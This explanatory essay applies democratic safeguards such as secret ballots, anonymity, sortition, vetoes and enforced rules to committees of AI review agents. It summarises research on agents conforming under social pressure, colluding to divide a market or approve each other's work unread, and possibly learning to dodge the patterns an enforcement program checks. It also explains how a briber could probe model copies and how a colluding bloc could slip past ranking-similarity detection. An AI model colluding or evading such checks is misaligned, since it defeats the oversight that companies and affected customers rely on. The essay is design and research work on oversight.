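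Agents might also have moral standing. Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues argued in 2024 that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will soon be conscious or have a morally significant kind of agency. Ignoring the interests of such systems would need a justification, and past democracies often gave bad ones for excluding people. But moral standing wouldn't entitle a review agent to a vote on refunds. A judge is an equal citizen but has no right to sit on every case, and courts exclude judges who have a stake in the outcome. Agents would have a stronger claim to a say in the rules about how companies treat them, although giving each agent an equal vote would favour whoever makes the most copies.

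### Secret ballots

A secret ballot discourages bribery because a voter can take the money and vote as they like without the buyer knowing. This works only if voters can't prove how they voted, which is why polling stations don't give voters a receipt showing their choices.

AI agents' votes are often hard to keep secret from someone trying to buy them. A buyer who has the same model, instructions and evidence as a committee member can offer the bribe to a copy and see how it votes. Li and Hai found that repeated samples from one model gave nearly identical votes, so the copy's vote usually predicts the member's. The buyer can also use copies to find out which members would vote the other way without a bribe, and so are worth bribing. A company can make this harder by keeping the instructions secret and giving each member some evidence that outsiders don't have. It should also publish only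 the verdict, because a count of nine to none reveals every vote.

A secret ballot does not protect an agent's vote from its owner. Secret ballots protected tenants and employees because landlords and bosses could not punish votes they could not see, but an owner can write the vote into the agent's instructions.

Hiding votes from the other members is more useful. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues, 2026) asked six models to vote on whether to display an apple or a banana in a room. The prompt gave the model a private preference for one fruit and said that the people it had asked preferred the other. Four of the six models switched to the others' choice more often if the prompt said that everyone would see their vote. GPT-5.1 didn't react to this alone, but it conformed more if the prompt added that the vote would affect its evaluation or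 that the group would continue working together. Neither fruit was a correct answer, so the experiment doesn't show whether public voting makes votes less accurate.

*Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels* (2026) used questions that do have right answers. Reviewers first judged harmless items on their own and then saw other reviewers' verdicts. After correctly judging an item safe, Qwen2.5 7B changed its verdict 6% of the time when the others stayed silent, 35% when three wrongly called the item unsafe and 91% when six did. Two of the other three models changed their verdicts every time even when the others stayed silent, so the test couldn't measure how social pressure affected them.

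Keeping agents' votes entirely secret would make it hard to hold anyone responsible. Citizens vote in secret, but legislators mostly vote in public because they act for others. Agents that decide on people's behalf also act for others, so the company running the committee should hide votes only until all members have voted, and then give auditors the full list of votes.

### Anonymous discussion

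Hiding who wrote each message can help agents judge arguments on their merits, provided that nothing else in the message reveals the writer. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) tested this in *When Identity Skews Debate* with groups of five copies of one model. Each agent reread its own last answer and one from another agent, then answered again. Normally the prompt labels each answer as the agent's own or another agent's. With these labels, on medical questions where the two answers differed, Qwen2.5 32B switched to the other agent's answer 80% of the time and kept its own 19% of the time. The model had no good reason for this preference, since copies of one model are equally reliable on average. Without the labels, it switched 51% of the time and kept its own answer 49% of the time.

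Without labels, agents on these questions abandoned right answers 64% less often, but they also corrected wrong answers 15% less often. When the agents are copies of the same model, a right agent is as likely to see a wrong answer as a wrong agent is to see a right one. Removing the labels therefore improves average accuracy unless agents with labels corrected wrong answers more than 4.3 times as often as they abandoned right ones. The labels had a similar but usually smaller effect in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and test.

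Even meaningless group labels can affect whether AI agents adopt each other's errors. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026), 12 models answered questions after seeing the same wrong answer from seven other participants. Without labels, the models adopted the wrong answer 13.3% of the time. When the prompt assigned the model to "Group Blue", it did so 16.4% of the time if the others were also blue and 4.2% if they were green. An agent that discounts outsiders will probably also discount them when they are right, so the lower figure isn't a sign of better judgment.

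Adding a dissenter who gave the right answer sometimes made models more likely to follow a wrong majority. Averaged over three kinds of group, models followed a wrong majority from their own group 16.7% of the time. This rate rose to 21.4% when the dissenter came from the other group, but barely changed when the dissenter came from their own. Asking the models to reason step by step removed most of these effects. A company that uses several makers' models could hide the makers' names and ask for step-by-step reasoning.

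Anonymity doesn't always have a measurable benefit. In *Peer Identity Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Evaluation*, Dietrich (2026) studied a system in which three agents rate political statements on scales from −2 to +2. If they disagree, they see each other's ratings and reasons and can revise their own. When model names were visible, agents moved towards the others by an average of 0.24 to 0.65 points, depending on the models. Hiding the names everywhere changed this by less than 0.09 points, and none of the differences was statistically significant. The differences are also too small to support Dietrich's conclusion that mixed panels are more robust than panels of copies, and agents in a panel of Claude copies moved less towards each other than agents in the mixed panel did.

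Agents' names can be hidden from each other without preventing an audit. *From Safety Risk to Design Principle* (Dietrich, 2026), an earlier paper, describes a version of the same system that removes model names before agents read each other's work and restores them in the records after the decision. Agents might still recognise another agent's style. They also can't discount the views of a member with a known conflict of interest, so the company has to exclude such members before the discussion starts.

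### Protected dissent

People often keep quiet because they fear for their jobs or friendships. Agents have less to lose, but they also withhold disagreement, and *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* calculates how much of this a group can tolerate. Suppose nearly everyone has the wrong answer. In each round, an agent that disagrees with the majority hides its view with probability c. An agent that hides its view adopts the majority's answer as its own with probability a. Among agents that speak up, visible disagreement produces corrections at a net rate γ (gamma). The right minority grows only if

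(1 − c) × γ > c × a, which means c < γ / (γ + a)

If γ is 0.6 and a is 0.5, the limit is 55%. In the first rounds, the minority that is right grows by 27% a round at c = 0.3 and shrinks by 17% a round at c = 0.7.

In the experiments, agents withheld dissent less when told to answer honestly and more when told to value cohesion. Forcing every disagreeing agent to repeat the majority view almost eliminated the gain from discussion. Forcing agents to state their own answers helped only one of the four models tested this way, GPT-4o-mini, because the other three already gave the same answers in public and private.

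Giving agents a right to speak does little good if no agent changes its mind. Models that reasoned before answering were more likely to adopt the majority's view, even in private, and switching reasoning off made discussion more useful. This seems to contradict Soffer and colleagues, but their models could work out the answer from the question, whereas here each agent had only part of the evidence and couldn't check the majority's claim alone. Protecting dissent should therefore include getting the dissenter's evidence to everyone, as Li and colleagues' experiments on shared facts also suggest.

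### Selection by lot

Drawing members at random makes them hard to bribe or target in advance. A party that controls a fifth of a large pool gets a majority on a nine-member panel in only 2% of draws. However, over 50 decisions it has a 63% chance of controlling at least one panel, so a lottery protects less well if one captured decision is enough. The draw must also come after the case is fixed, and nobody should be able to repeat it until they like the result.

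A lottery can't add variety that the pool lacks. If all 1,000 agents in a pool run on one model, every panel will have the same blind spots. Human assemblies have a related problem. *Maximally Random Sortition* (2026) explains that their lotteries can't draw directly from the population because many people decline to take part. Organisers instead invite a large random sample and draw the panel from those who volunteer. According to *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* (2025), these volunteers usually differ a lot from the population in demographics and ideology, so the selection has to correct for the difference.

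Suppose a pool contains 900 agents that run on model X, 50 on Y and 50 on Z. If the company draws nine agents at random, X agents will hold a majority 99.9% of the time. The company could instead draw three agents from each model. Each Y agent would then have a 6% chance of selection and each X agent a 0.33% chance, so an owner could gain influence by entering agents that run on Y. *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* warns that unequal chances also encourage manipulation in human lotteries. The inequality itself matters less with agents, because people have a claim to an equal chance and a review agent probably doesn't. To stop owners from gaining by entering more copies, the company could draw owners first and then choose among their models.

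### Rotation and limited terms

Regularly replacing members can break up alliances, unless the newcomers have the same orders or soon learn the same habits, as they often did in Cahyono's experiments.

Rotation works better against agents that collude because they expect future favours. In the earlier example of two reviewers who approve each other's work unread, collusion lasts only if the discount factor is at least 0.6. Suppose it is 0.9, but the company keeps each pair together from one week to the next with probability s. The effective discount factor is then 0.9 × s, which is too low to sustain collusion if s is below two-thirds. This assumes that new partners don't know how an agent treated its old ones. Rotation also wastes knowledge, since an agent that has reviewed the refund service for months may know its weak points.

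### Supermajorities and vetoes

Requiring more approvals makes sense if a wrong approval does much more harm than a delay and if those who can block a decision do so honestly. The risks of wrong approval and delay depend on how many seats it takes to pass a change and how many it takes to stop one. The table assumes nine independent agents that are each right 80% of the time.

| Approvals required | Seats needed to pass a change alone | Seats needed to block one | Good changes approved | Faulty changes approved |
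|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five | 5 | 5 | 98% | 2% |
| Seven | 7 | 3 | 74% | 0.03% |
| Nine | 9 | 1 | 13% | Almost none |

In human constitutions, vetoes often protect a minority's rights, even though they can also block good laws. Code reviewers have no such rights to protect, so the company needs a veto only to prevent harm. Requiring proof for a veto makes it much less likely to block good changes. If an agent must supply a test that the code fails, an honest agent can still stop the double refund, but a hostile agent would have to forge a test to block a sound change. This doesn't work for objections that nobody can test, such as a claim that a design will be hard to maintain.

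### Separation of powers

Dividing a decision among several bodies helps if they have different interests and make different mistakes. James Madison wrote in 1788 that each branch of government needs a motive to resist the others. Agents in different roles may have no such motive if one owner writes all their instructions.

Suppose a reviewer and a tester each miss one fault in five, and a change must pass both. If their errors are independent, 4% of faults get through. If their errors have a correlation (φ) of 0.4, close to what Kohli measured between judges, 10% get through. If both roles run on the same model and always miss the same faults, 20% get through, the same as with either check alone.

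Adding agents doesn't necessarily divide power. *AuthorityLens* (2026) proposes finding the smallest groups of participants that can carry out an action. If one agent writes a change, another approves it and a third deploys it, all three must cooperate. But if the deploying agent can also edit the approval record, it can act without the other two.

#### AgentCity

*AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) proposes a full separation of powers for agents with different owners. Agents pass rules for shared tasks, software carries them out, and people settle disputes. The rules are smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that anyone can read. A proposal needs five sponsors. The agents take a straw poll, discuss for up to three rounds in random speaking order, and then rank all the options. A program rejects any result that exceeds the budget or breaks other fixed limits. Every agent has a registered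 human owner, who loses a deposit if the agent misbehaves.

The April 2026 paper describes a planned experiment and its predictions, but has no results yet. The experiment will compare four versions of the system, from one with no rules to one with all three branches, with 200 agents over 200 rounds. Fifteen per cent of the agents will be adversarial from the start. Halfway through, the researchers will add ten agents that avoid work and a bloc of five that submit identical rankings, and remove 20 trusted agents. They predict the system will detect at least 80% of such blocs by looking for agents with unusually similar rankings.

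A check that flags identical rankings may also flag honest agents. Five options have only 120 possible rankings, so if 200 agents ranked them at random, about three groups of five or more would match exactly. With 20 options, such chance matches would almost never occur, but copies of one model could still submit similar rankings because they evaluate options in similar ways. A colluding bloc could avoid detection by agreeing only on its first choice.

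The design also depends on some parties being trustworthy. Four "clerk" agents register members, manage the discussion, supply evidence and turn decisions into code, and Ruan and Zhang assume that nobody has compromised them. The human judges must also be honest. A judge can be the sole approver of the same kind of decision at most twice in a row, and removing a judge takes a two-thirds vote. Ruan and Zhang estimate that bribing enough judges would cost 67% to 80% of the value at stake, and they call such bribery irrational. But by that estimate, a briber who gained the full value could still profit.

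### Appeals to people outside the committee

An appeal can correct a committee's error only if the case reaches someone who knows or notices something the members don't. Sending only split votes to people misses the errors on which the members agree. Kota's panel split on 211 questions, and reviewing those could have corrected at most 89 of its 203 errors. A random tenth of the unanimous verdicts would have given people 98 more to review, about 11 of them wrong. That is few errors for the extra work, but the company would have learned how far to trust a unanimous verdict.

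At ten minutes each, reviewing the 211 split questions would also have taken 35 hours. A reviewer with too many cases may just confirm the committee's verdict, so reviewers should form their own view before seeing it.

Appeals have a purpose besides improving accuracy. If an agent refuses a customer a refund, the customer may reasonably want a person to hear the case, even when the committee is usually right. The decision affects the customer, who never agreed to let agents make it. The customer must be able to start this kind of appeal, but the company can choose which cases to review for accuracy.

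### Written rules and enforced rules

All of these safeguards need enforcement, and telling agents to obey a rule may not be enough. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) compared a written ban on collusion with an enforced one. In each run, two agents acted as firms that sold two goods and chose how much of each to produce. The more they produced, the lower the price. They could raise profits by dividing the market, each specialising in one good.

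The study tested GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each paired with itself and with the others. Some agents had no rule, some had a ban written in their prompts, and some had an enforced ban. To enforce the ban, a program checked each round for signs of market division. It first issued warnings, then imposed fines of 35% to 100% of a round's profit, and finally suspended the firm from the market. Firms could regain good standing by competing again.

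| Rule | Runs with severe collusion | Runs with strong or severe collusion | Average collusion score (0 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | 71.1% | 3.10 |
| Written ban | 44.4% | 68.9% | 3.02 |
| Enforced ban | 5.6% | 24.4% | 1.82 |

With 90 runs in each group, the small difference between no rule and a written ban could easily be due to chance. The written ban lowered the score from 3.20 to 2.40 for Grok pairs but raised it from 2.93 to 3.60 for GPT-5 Mini pairs. The enforced ban lowered the score in all six pairings.

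Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues explain this by saying that collusion doesn't pay if the chance of a penalty times its size is at least the extra profit. If collusion earns an extra $100 a round and the program catches it half the time, the penalty must be at least $200. Under a ban without penalties, colluding agents keep the full $100.

Agents still broke the enforced rule often. The program fined firms 427 times, and 81 of the 90 runs had at least one warning, fine or suspension. The program checked for some of the same patterns the researchers used to score collusion, so agents may have learned to avoid those patterns rather than collusion in general. The enforced version also told agents their status in every round, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of these notices from the effect of the fines.

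### What simulated polities cannot show

A written charter appeared to work much better in a simulated democracy. *Democracy-in-Silico* (Srinivasan and Patapati, 2025) describes a society of 17 agents: ten citizens, four legislators, a prime minister, a news outlet and a mediator. The characters had traumas, hidden agendas and fears, and went through a budget crisis and a water shortage over ten sessions. A program measured power-seeking by searching speeches, bills and news reports for language such as calls to bypass the legislature.

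| Rules | Power-seeking index | Policies passed |
|---|---|---|
| Weak charter, free debate | 1.85 | 2 |
| Charter with explicit principles, free debate | 0.92 | 6 |
| Charter with explicit principles, AI mediator | 0.45 | 9 |

The charter was part of the agents' prompts and told them to include minorities and put public welfare first. Agents with such instructions will use less authoritarian language, whether or not they would give up power. In the market experiment, agents could earn more by breaking the ban, and the researchers measured what the agents produced. These differences probably explain much of why the two results differ.

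Srinivasan and Patapati ran each set of rules only a few times. Their published figures all come from a winner-takes-all voting system, so they don't show whether proportional representation would have done better. The figures also don't cover a mediator combined with the weak charter, so the mediator's effect on its own is unknown.

Simulated societies also have more fundamental limits. DeepSeek-R1 played all the citizens and legislators, so the society had far less variety than its biographies suggest. A character's ambition comes from a script, and the agents have no careers or property to lose. Real opponents would also search the rules for gaps. Most importantly, a simulation can't show that a system is legitimate, because no real people have consented to it or can remove those in charge. AgentCity's planned experiment has a similar limit. A program with fixed rules will play the human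 judges, so the experiment can't show whether real judges would be careful or fast enough.

### Safeguards that are easier with agents

#### Resets

A company can restore an agent to the same saved state before every case, which a court cannot do with a juror, so the agent has no favours to return and no grudges. The agent also forgets what it has learned about the code. Cahyono found that wiping memories ended collusion only if the reward for it had stopped. The company must control the saved state, or an owner could save a version that already has corrupt instructions. If agents turn out to have interests of their own, there may also be a moral objection to erasing their memories.

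#### Repeated trials

A company can test whether a detail such as the author's name affects a committee's decision by resubmitting the case with only that detail changed. For a committee of nine agents, running both versions 20 times each takes 360 individual reviews instead of nine. The test won't reveal a mistake that the agents make every time.

The company has to fix the number of trials in advance and count them all. If a committee approves a particular faulty change 20% of the time, an author who can submit it ten times has an 89% chance of getting it through. Attackers who have copies of the members can also test thousands of misleading comments in private and submit only the one that works best.

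#### Full records

Software can save every message, vote, tool call and model version. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' program, for example, logged all its sanctions and could not delete entries from the log, only add them. Such records let an auditor rerun a disputed decision or find out who changed an agent's instructions.

Someone still has to read the records, and the METR investigators had to leave most of that work to other agents. The records may also contain customers' data. Members who can read them can punish colleagues for voting the other way, and a vote buyer who can read them can check how a member voted, which a secret ballot is meant to prevent. The company should keep the records from the members and their owners, and give access only to auditors who have no stake in the verdict.
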